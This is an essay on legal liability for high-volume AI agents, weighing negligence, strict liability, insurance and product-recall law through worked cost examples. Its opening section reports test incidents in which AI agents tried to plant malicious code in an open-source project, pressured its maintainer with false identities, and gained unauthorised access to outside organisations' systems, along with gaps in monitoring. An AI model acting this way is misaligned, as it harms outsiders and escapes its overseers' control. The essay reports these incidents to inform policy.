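An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supports the claim that AI systems can commit serious misconduct without producing much output. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and a single model took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer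 refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Even if each run had included 1,000 actions that could do harm, the test would have included only 122,000 such actions, so a law with a threshold of 1 million actions a year would not have applied.

A duty based on total expected harm might have applied, because 10 runs in 122 is about 8% and the possible losses were large. But someone would have had to estimate the rate and the losses in advance. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement as capabilities advanced, so an estimate made before the test would probably have been too low. A rule requiring live monitoring of any agent with open internet access would not have needed such an estimate.

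AISI detected the incident through general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test as it ran. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. Restricting internet access protects outsiders in every run, whether there are 10 or 10,000.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found similar incidents at a much lower rate. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to a later Anthropic assessment (2026), a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts found these incidents, a rate of about one in 47,000. The scan missed some transcripts it should have covered, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them.

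The AISI result is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it is not sure how far the agents understood that their actions were real. Volume also still matters, since a hundred times as many runs under the same conditions would probably have led to about a hundred times as many incidents.

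### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer can use a new model internally before any customer has access to it. Even with no outside users, the agents may be able to change the company's code or reach its unreleased models. After its own incident and those at Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI warned that capable agents in internal research settings may cause harm without anyone misusing a public product.

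The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its agents work more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. The Institute concludes that evaluation before deployment is still necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

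A per-deployment duty can cover a company's internal use of its own system if the law counts that use as deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The EU's position is less clear. Under the AI Act, a company that uses its own system for its intended purpose has put the system into service. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer whose unreleased model writes code for its researchers could argue that all this work is research.

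Internal use is a stronger objection to counting users than to counting outputs. A developer with no outside users may still run thousands of agents on its own software, and those agents could easily take a billion actions a year. An output threshold would then cover the developer.

### A hundred users and a hundred million

If the duty depends only on what a system is for, a system with 100 users carries the same duty as one with 100 million. That is a problem, as the earlier example of the better test shows. Requiring every retailer to buy the test would make the smallest spend $50,000 to prevent $100 of harm in the first year, while requiring it of none would leave the largest retailer's customers exposed to $10 million of avoidable losses, unless that retailer bought the test anyway because of its liability.

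Defenders of the per-deployment view can reply that the AI Act already adjusts for company size. A provider's quality management system must be proportionate to its size. Small and medium-sized companies may simplify parts of that system and use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and assessment fees must take their size into account. The July amendment extended some of this relief to somewhat larger companies, so that a growing firm would not suddenly face the full burden.

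But these provisions mostly depend on the size of the company. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise uses staff, turnover and assets. A start-up with ten employees could run a high-risk system that makes a billion decisions a year and still qualify for relief, while a large bank that uses a credit model for 100 applicants would not qualify.

Much of the relief for small firms also concerns paperwork. A small provider of a high-risk system must still meet the requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The relief therefore does little to answer the objection about volume.

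A stronger reply relies on the Act's general standards. The Act requires oversight to be commensurate with risk, which it defines as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity. These correspond roughly to p and L, but nothing in the definition clearly corresponds to N. The definition does not settle whether the probability refers to one decision or to a year of operation. Volume is irrelevant on the first reading but matters a great deal on the second, since a harmful action in any given year is unlikely for the smallest retailer but practically certain for the other two.

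Other parts of the Act address the amount of use more directly. Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that assess people's credit, must describe how often they intend to use a high-risk system when they assess its effect on fundamental rights, and update the assessment if the frequency changes. The Commission must consider how widely companies use a type of system before adding it to the high-risk list.

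Anyone who relies on these provisions concedes much of the objection, because the provisions make the amount of care required depend partly on scale. The argument from severity still supports a minimum that applies from the first output: tests for the gravest harms, a way to stop the system and someone responsible for watching it. But it doesn't justify identical duties above that minimum. A company also can't work out from a general requirement of proportionality how much more monitoring a billion actions need than 10,000.

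## The case for duties set by total expected harm

The best-known method for working out how much precaution a risk justifies comes from an American case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, workers from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the ropes of a row of moored barges, and six of the barges broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

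In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand explained that no general rule could settle when an owner may leave a barge unattended. The answer depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the injury L that would follow, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand held that in a busy wartime harbour it was fair to expect someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the barge's sinking.

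Hand's P was the probability that the barge would break away while nobody was aboard, not the probability that any one movement of a barge would go wrong. Hand noted that P was higher in a crowded harbour where tugs were constantly shifting barges. The amount of activity therefore affected the result, although the formula has no separate symbol for it. An AI agent's actions are easy to count, so the formula can include volume as a separate term.

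### Putting volume into the formula

Suppose a precaution lowers an agent's error rate by d. Over a year with N outputs, it prevents N × d harmful ones and saves N × d × L, where L is the average loss per harmful output. The Hand formula compares this saving with the cost of the precaution. Simons (2008) describes this as a marginal comparison of each precaution's extra cost, including any benefits lost by taking it, with the extra harm it would prevent.

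A per-output precaution is a safety measure that the company pays for again with each output, such as a human check. If it costs b each time, the formula requires it when

N × b < N × d × L, or more simply b < d × L

The volume appears on both sides and cancels. A fixed-cost precaution is one that the company pays for once, whatever the volume, such as a better test before release. If it costs F, the formula requires it when

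F < N × d × L, or equivalently N > F ÷ (d × L)

This time the volume stays in, and the precaution becomes due once N is large enough.

The retailer's agent harms a customer once in 100,000 actions, with an average loss of $2,000. Halving that error rate saves one cent per action (0.000005 × $2,000), so a check that halves it is worth buying only if it costs less than a cent per action, whether the agent acts 10,000 times a year or a billion. An employee who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds reviewing each action costs about 17 cents per action. Even a check that caught every error would be worth only two cents per action, which pays for less than four seconds of the employee's time.

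Now suppose a $500,000 test programme would also halve the error rate. The programme would be required above 50 million actions a year ($500,000 ÷ $0.01 per action).

| Actions a year | Yearly harm prevented by halving the error rate | Cost of the test programme | Yearly cost of a 17-cent check on every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $500,000 | $1,700 |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1.7 million |
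| 1 billion | $10 million | $500,000 | $170 million |

For the largest retailer, the programme saves 20 times what it costs, but for the other two it costs more than it saves. At all three volumes, checking every action costs 17 times what it saves.

So volume alone is a reason to spend more on fixed-cost precautions, but not to take more care over each output, and it can even be a reason to take less. Once the largest retailer has bought the programme, its error rate is 1 in 200,000, and halving it again would save only half a cent per action. An automated check that halves the error rate for 0.7 cents per action would therefore no longer be worth buying, although it would have been before the programme.

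Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, reach a similar result with a formal model of accidents caused by robots that people operate. They treat the manufacturer's research as a "durable precaution", because a safer algorithm stays safer however often people use it. The model makes the simplifying assumption, not drawn from accident data, that expected harm is inversely proportional to research spending, so the best amount of spending rises with the square root of use. If use grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, research spending should grow tenfold. The operator's best level of care in each use does not depend directly on the amount of use, but it falls as research makes the robot safer.

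An average over all actions can hide a few dangerous ones. Suppose account closures make up one in 1,000 of the agent's actions and cause all the harm. Each closure then carries $20 of expected harm, and a 17-cent check that catches half the errors saves $10. The check is worth buying even for the smallest retailer, which closes ten accounts a year. A company should choose which outputs to check by how dangerous they are, whatever its volume.

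The 50 million figure is based on constant values of L and d. The threshold would be lower if higher volumes also made each error more costly. The figure also includes only one year of savings. If the tested agent stayed in use for two years, the programme would be required at 25 million actions a year. Finally, the threshold is applied to each retailer separately. If ten retailers each run the same developer's agent 10 million times a year, none of them would have to buy the programme alone, but their combined 100 million actions would justify the developer buying it.

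A precaution can also do harm. Perry (2024) argues that courts and scholars have mostly left this harm out of the Hand formula, even though precautions may expose people to new risks or deprive them of benefits. For example, the test programme might make the agent so cautious that it wrongly refuses more refunds. If these refusals cost customers 0.4 cents per action, the net saving would fall to 0.6 cents and the threshold would rise to about 83 million actions. If they cost customers more than a cent per action, the programme would do more harm than good at every volume.

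### Staying small to avoid the duty

A duty that begins at a certain volume gives companies a reason to stay below it. Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, illustrate this with a factory that could prevent all harm from its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output the factory earns $1,000 and causes $110 of harm. At high output it earns $1,100 and causes $130. Negligence law requires the taller smokestack only at high output, where paying for it would leave the factory with $980, so the owner prefers to keep output low. High output with the taller smokestack would be better overall, because it yields $980, while low output yields only $890 after subtracting the harm to neighbours.

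The same could happen with the test programme. A retailer at 49 million actions a year causes $980,000 of expected harm and doesn't have to buy the programme. Suppose that growing to 60 million actions would bring in another $200,000 of profit. The retailer will not spend $500,000 on tests to earn $200,000, so it stays at 49 million, even though at 60 million actions with the programme it would cause only $600,000 of expected harm.

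Strict liability removes this incentive. If the retailer had to pay for all the harm, expanding and buying the programme would leave it $80,000 better off. The problem is also likely to be worse under a statute with a published threshold than in court, because a company can't predict exactly where a jury would set the line.

### Whose risks count

The calculation works only if a court adds up the risks to all the retailer's customers. The test programme would reduce expected losses by $1 a year for a customer whose account the agent handles 100 times a year. If the court compared that dollar with the programme's $500,000 cost, it would never require the programme.

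According to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the California Law Review, the standard interpretation of the Hand formula adds up the burdens and risks across everyone affected. Scholars teach the formula this way, and defendants have relied on this interpretation in cases such as the one over the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. Ramakrishnan observes that in negligence cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies and the model's overall fatality rate.

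But juries don't usually receive an equation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they only have to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. A lawyer can tell them that the agent acts a billion times a year and that a $500,000 programme would have spared 5,000 customers, but they don't have to do any division with those figures.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* also objects on moral grounds to adding up costs and risks across people, because many small costs can together outweigh a serious risk to one person, even if nobody who bears those costs would lose much. It proposes comparing individuals first, starting with the person whom the precaution would burden most and the person who faces the greatest expected injury.

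For AI agents, comparing total costs and benefits can give a different answer from comparing what each person would gain or lose. Suppose the retailer with 10 million actions a year has 100,000 customers and would pass on the cost of the test programme at $5 each. The programme would cost $500,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm, so its total cost would be five times its benefit. But if all the harm falls on 100 customers whose records the agent tends to misread, each of them would avoid an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Comparing individuals then favours the programme, because nobody would pay more than $5.

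However, the two methods agree when everyone faces the same risk. If the harm were spread evenly over the 100,000 customers, each would pay $5 to avoid an expected loss of $1, so the programme would not be worth buying on either method. With a million customers and 100 million actions, each would pay 50 cents to avoid the same expected loss, so the programme would be worth buying on either method.

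Refusing to add up harms across customers would have absurd results. If the company counted as a single person with a burden of $500,000, that burden would outweigh a $1 loss to each customer, even if the company had a billion customers. Total expected harm is therefore a sound basis for a duty when customers share a risk about equally. When a fault affects a small group, as with an agent that confuses people who share a surname, the law should also consider how much each member stands to lose.

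### Care and activity level

A company can use the Hand formula to decide which precautions to take, but not how often its agent should act. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) argued on economic grounds that strict liability restrains the level of activity and negligence does not, as in the earlier example of the truck driver's scenic route.

Careful drivers still occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under a negligence rule they owe nothing for these accidents, so they may drive even when they have little reason to. Strict liability makes them weigh the expected harm against the value of the trip. They remain just as careful, because they still save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

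Shavell extends the argument to businesses, whose prices affect how much people buy. If competing taxi firms owe nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, their fares don't include the cost of those accidents, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the accidents and demand falls.

Suppose the retailer has bought the test programme, so each action now carries one cent of expected harm. It has a million accounts and is considering having the agent review them nightly instead of weekly. That would add 313 million actions and about $3.1 million of expected harm a year. If the extra reviews are worth only $1 million to the retailer, they do more harm than good. If the retailer had to pay for the harm, it would keep the weekly schedule. Under negligence, it would switch to nightly reviews, because it has taken all the required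 precautions and so wouldn't be liable.

Customers might restrain the retailer by shopping elsewhere, but few know how often its agent closes the wrong account, and some victims are not customers at all, like the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post. Shavell finds that when the victims are the seller's own customers, a negligence rule leads to the right amount of activity if they judge the risk correctly. Diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning will consider that risk when deciding whether to eat out, but those who underestimate it will eat out too often. Strict liability avoids this problem because the price of a meal then includes the cost of the harm.

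Victims can often reduce the risk too, by taking care or by exposing themselves less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The better rule depends on whose activity matters more. A retailer decides how often its agent acts on an account, and customers can do little about it short of closing the account, so this argument favours strict liability for the retailer.

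Which company pays also matters. Guerra and colleagues would make the manufacturer pay for accidents that happen despite due care by both the operator and the victim. The manufacturer could then pass on the expected liability as a per-use fee. For an AI agent, the developer might charge the retailer an extra cent per action, and the retailer would have to decide whether nightly reviews were worth $3.1 million in fees.

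Fairness also supports setting duties by total expected harm. Even after the test programme, the largest retailer's agent harms about 5,000 customers a year. If no further precaution is worth its cost, those customers have no negligence claim and together bear $10 million of losses. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the Hand formula for leaving other people to bear risks like these whenever a court considers the risks reasonable.

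### Is releasing a dangerous model negligent?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies the point about activity level to frontier AI, the most advanced models. Weil writes that if someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they followed the usual safety practices but not whether they should have trained and released the model at all.

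In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Because no reasonable precaution would have stopped them, "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Weil proposes that courts instead treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger are already liable under that doctrine, however careful they are.

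Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Even if the release counts as a choice about activity level, courts sometimes find a defendant negligent for doing something at all. In a 2014 Pennsylvania case, the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ground, Lord Reid reasoned that people should not play there at all if they could not do so without substantial risk.

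Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury punish a driver for taking a scenic route. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms, which allow ordinary driving but do not similarly allow a company to release a dangerous model. The early lawsuits offer some support. Ramakrishnan found none in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's harmful behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

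The two scholars partly disagree about what judges will do. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil says that the narrow inquiry is a matter of practice, not formal doctrine. If so, a court is free to adopt Ramakrishnan's view. I expect that view to prevail in a case over the release of a clearly dangerous model, since a jury is unlikely to sympathise with a company that knew of a grave risk and went ahead anyway.

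That answer does not apply well to an agent that is safe enough to release and then runs more and more often. The drug was too harmful for anyone, and Lord Reid was considering a ground where any game would be too dangerous. Each action by the retailer's agent carries one cent of expected harm, and most are worth far more. A court that accepted the agent's release could hardly find carelessness just because the agent had run a billion times, since the billionth action is no more dangerous than the first. The excessive actions are those worth less than a cent, which resemble the driver's scenic miles.

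Negligence law might still apply to some large decisions. A company that switches from weekly to nightly reviews makes that decision once, probably after estimating the benefit in writing, and an injured customer's lawyer could compare that estimate with the $3.1 million of expected harm. But most growth comes gradually, from new customers and new uses, and leaves no single decision for a court to judge. Negligence law can make a high-throughput agent safer as its volume grows by requiring more fixed-cost precautions, but discouraging actions that are not worth their risk requires strict liability or a charge per action.

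The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities is poorly suited to this task because courts generally reserve it for uncommon activities. Ramakrishnan notes that the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes any activity in common use. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread to many developers. Strict liability under the doctrine would then disappear as the activity grew and its total harm rose. Shavell (2018) argues against the restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

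Legislatures can set it aside. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would probably not help a customer who loses $2,000. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different uses and harms call for different rules, including negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation. Under that approach, a state could impose strict liability for the routine errors of high-throughput agents and keep negligence for decisions to release frontier models.

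### Losses larger than a company's assets

Strict liability makes a company consider total expected harm only up to the amount it can pay, as the earlier example of a developer with $5 billion in assets showed. In a second example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. Under strict liability, the developer faces the same 1% chance of losing everything either way, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit.

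Under a negligence rule, the safer release could help the developer escape liability, and with so much at stake, even slightly better odds of escaping it are valuable. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can argue more strongly for good testing and safeguards under negligence, because these measures offer some protection against ruin. Under strict liability, they would offer none once the catastrophe had happened.

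Small errors can create the same problem at high volume. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that causes two cents of expected harm per action. At 100 million actions a year, the expected annual harm equals the company's total assets. At a billion, it is ten times those assets, and most of the injured customers would collect nothing.

Compulsory insurance would help here. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for some uses of AI and compares it to the liability insurance that most American states require drivers to carry. An insurer that had to cover the start-up's errors would need to charge about two cents per action, plus its own costs. The premium would rise with volume and fall if the start-up made its agent safer.

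Insurance cannot cover a loss of $5 trillion. For risks of that size, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The court would make the developer pay for the uninsurable risk it had taken as well as for the harm it had done. Whether this is enough depends on how often such accidents occur. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Punitive damages would probably not be enough if there were only ten, and Weil suggests that regulators might have to approve models before release.

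A duty that applies before release does not depend on what the developer could pay afterwards. A regulator could treat the $5 trillion risk as five times as serious as the $1 trillion one and demand correspondingly more protection. But it would have to estimate both the probability and the loss in advance, and any estimate will be very uncertain for a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas frequent small errors are much easier to measure.

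Companies may prefer not to measure their error rates. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating their products' risks, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them, and argues that strict liability makes evidence about the causes of harm even more costly to the company that produces it. A duty based on N × p × L therefore needs a separate duty to measure the error rate p. Small retailers see too few errors to measure it themselves, so the developer would have to do it.

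## How product liability and recall law count units

A company that makes a million kettles has much the same problem as one whose AI agent acts a million times a year, because even a very low failure rate will hurt someone. Product liability, the law on compensation for injuries from defective goods, has dealt with this problem for decades. Recall law separately requires manufacturers to report dangerous goods and to repair, replace or refund them. The number of units matters much more in recall law than in product liability.

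### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes three kinds of product defect, and each concerns a different unit. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item. If a worker leaves a wire loose in one kettle, that kettle is defective because it departs from the maker's design. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent and the other 999,999 kettles are sound.

A design defect affects a whole product line. If the lid falls off every kettle when someone pours, each kettle matches the design and the design is at fault. A warning defect is a flaw in what the maker told all its buyers, such as instructions that don't mention that the handle gets hot.

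Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, while liability for design defects is often closer to negligence. According to Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, the Third Restatement's 1998 volume on products moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under this test, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Some states instead use a test based on how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. Ramakrishnan regards that test as similar in practice to inferring carelessness from an obvious malfunction.

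### Which kind of defect is a wrong output?

The retailer's agent closes the wrong account once in 100,000 actions, running the same software that handled the other 99,999 correctly. This is why, as Herbosch noted, American law usually treats erroneous outputs as design defects. The error resembles a manufacturing defect because it is rare and the retailer never intended it, but a true manufacturing defect would be something like a copy of the model that was corrupted during installation and now behaves differently from all the others.

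The classification can make a large financial difference. American product liability mostly covers injuries and damage to other property, not purely financial losses, so suppose each of the agent's errors does $2,000 of damage to a customer's property. At a billion actions a year, the damage comes to $20 million. If each error were a manufacturing defect, the company liable for the agent would owe all of it, however careful it had been. If the errors came from the design, the company would owe nothing unless a reasonable alternative design would have avoided some of them.

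One argument for the stricter treatment is that the reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable also apply to wrong outputs. Courts imposed that liability for flawed items partly because a buyer can't detect the flaw or find out what went wrong in the factory, while the maker can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. But identifying a manufacturing defect requires a standard to compare the item with, such as a kettle's blueprint, and a chatbot's developer has no blueprint for each reply. The comparison is easier for narrow actions. If the retailer instructed its agent to close an account only at the customer's request, a court can easily see that a particular closure broke the instruction.

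A design claim requires evidence about many outputs. The victim might argue that the agent should have asked customers to confirm before it closed their accounts. A court would then need to know how many wrong closures the extra step would prevent and how much trouble it would cause everyone else, and the victim's own case provides very little evidence about either.

The retailer could also warn customers that its agent sometimes makes mistakes. A warning takes about as much work to write for a hundred customers as for a million, and it might prompt some of them to check their accounts. It would not help victims who are not customers and never see it.

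### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It has no exception for AI systems, and its recitals give them as an example of software. Hyperdimensional nevertheless writes that Europe's rules on software liability don't apply to AI systems, a claim that may stem from the European Commission's decision to drop a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

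The Directive treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, without dividing defects into three kinds. Courts must consider all the circumstances. The Directive lists several, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release and any recall, but not the number of units.

One failure can be enough for a claim. Under the European rule, a court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may then try to prove otherwise. This is close to Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, except that the European presumption is mandatory.

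The old rules took account of volume in one respect, by letting each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Germany set its cap at €85 million, which a producer would have reached after 850 claims averaging €100,000. The new Directive forbids national laws from capping liability to victims, so a producer's liability now keeps rising with the number of people its products injure.

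It also removes the 500 ECU minimum for property damage claims. Suppose a faulty program destroys €200 of property in each of 100,000 homes. Under the old rules, the victims could have claimed nothing, but now they can claim the full €20 million. This matters for high-throughput agents, whose errors will often be small and numerous.

Many of those errors will still fall outside the Directive, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A customer who loses money because an agent closed the wrong account has no claim for the money alone, but might have one if the closure also destroyed family photographs.

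Where the Directive does apply, liability can continue long after the sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later, but not if the defect comes from a software update within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The European Union also counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a retailer that builds its own agent could be liable. American product liability is narrower here. Ramakrishnan points out that it covers only products that are sold or distributed, which leaves out a model that its developer uses internally or one stolen from the developer's servers.

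### Are chatbots products in American law?

American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on chatbots is a federal court's May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let her product claims proceed where they arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

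That distinction partly determines which unit a court will examine. The lack of an age check affected every conversation on the app, while a particular remark about suicide occurred in only one. A victim who sues under the *Garcia* approach therefore has to challenge the app's design, even if a particular reply caused the harm.

The ruling has limited weight as precedent. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits, and whether the chatbot was a product was still an open question. Courts have disagreed about other software. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a California trial court that held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. The California court still let the plaintiffs sue for negligence.

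AI companies dispute that product liability law applies to their chatbots. In a case over a man's suicide, Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product liability. National Law Review reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California lawsuits against it. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company again denied that ChatGPT is a product.

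Google's argument is reasonable for a claim about a single reply, because a chatbot may answer the next user differently, leaving a jury no identical unit to compare. It is much weaker for a claim about a missing age check, which is the same for every user. If courts classify chatbots as services, victims will mostly have to rely on negligence, and *Walters v. OpenAI* showed that a negligence claim over one output also leads to an inquiry into the whole system.

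### The Ford Pinto memo

In the popular story of the Ford Pinto, the company calculated that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the car's fuel tank, so it didn't fix the tank. The evidence is a Ford memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires in crashes. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the memo's figures.

The memo estimated that a safety improvement would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the burning of 2,100 vehicles. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. The improvement would cost $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, or about $137 million, almost three times the estimated benefit.

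The size of the fleet has no effect on that conclusion, as the same calculation for smaller fleets shows.

| Vehicles | Deaths prevented | Total benefit | Total cost at $11 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 1.8 | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| 1.25 million | 18 | $5 million | $13.8 million |
| 12.5 million | 180 | $49.5 million | $137.5 million |

The benefit is about $4 per vehicle and the cost is $11. The number of vehicles multiplies both amounts, so it doesn't change which is larger. The same is true of a per-output precaution under the Hand formula.

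The value assigned to a life, by contrast, does change the result. With the memo's other figures unchanged, the improvement would have been worth making if each death were valued at more than about $690,000. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has used a value above $13 million, or somewhat under $2 million in early-1970s prices. At $1.8 million per death, the benefit would have been more than twice the cost.

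The answer would also change if the cost of the correction were fixed, regardless of the number of vehicles. If a single $10 million software correction had prevented the same harm, it would have been worth making for any fleet above about 2.5 million vehicles. Many corrections to AI agents have a fixed cost like this, so the Pinto arithmetic is a poor guide to them.

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the popular story misrepresents the memo. Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), an essay by a critic of American injury lawsuits, summarises his findings. The memo was about rollover fires in American cars in general, not the rear-end collisions that made the Pinto notorious. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who used monetary values for life in their own decisions and had supplied the $200,000 figure. The memo didn't cover what Ford might have to pay victims.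 Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was fairly typical for its time and class.

None of this clears Ford of blame for the Pinto's fuel tank. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* There was evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and could have protected it cheaply. A car can also have an average record overall but an unusually high risk in one type of crash.

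### When a defect leads to a recall

In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats. A recall has to include every vehicle with the dangerous design because nobody can tell in advance which few would catch fire.

The US Consumer Product Safety Act makes the number of units an explicit factor in reporting defects in household goods. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, whether because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products distributed, the severity of the risk, or something else. A minor hazard may therefore require a report if it affects a million kettles but not if it affects ten. Under the Commission's rules, however, even one defective product can be enough if the injury would be serious or is likely to happen.

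The Act also sets a fixed threshold. A manufacturer must report to the Commission if, within a set two-year period, at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff. The threshold is three whether the company sold 1,000 units or 10 million, so a popular product can trigger a report at a far lower rate of injury than a rare one. That makes sense if the purpose is to find the products that hurt the most people, but a regulator who wants to know which products are unusually dangerous must also know how many were in use.

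The leading case on cars, *United States v. General Motors* (1975), combines the count with the rate. It concerned wheels that had broken on GM pickup trucks. GM blamed the breakages on owners overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable misuse but not from ordinary ageing and wear. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of all the vehicles. Whether it is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety.

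Under a similar test, the largest retailer's agent might well be defective, because its 10,000 harmful actions a year are more than a trivial number, even though they are only 0.001% of the total. The retailer could answer that comparable agents fail ten times as often. The smallest retailer's agent errs about once in ten years. A single wrong closure would probably not be significant, but a failure that put someone's life at risk might be.

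*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes how the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, fined GM $35 million, the maximum penalty, for failing to report a defective ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. GM's recalls for this and other defects eventually reached 29 million vehicles. The law at the time allowed up to $7,000 per violation and treated each vehicle as a separate violation, but capped the total for a related series of violations. GM would have reached the cap with only 5,000 cars, so the penalty could not reflect the millions it had sold with the faulty switch.

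Even so, Ramakrishnan thinks that the prospect of regulatory sanctions often encourages manufacturers of dangerous products to test for risks and disclose them, and that AI developers have less of this incentive.

### Production thresholds for carmakers

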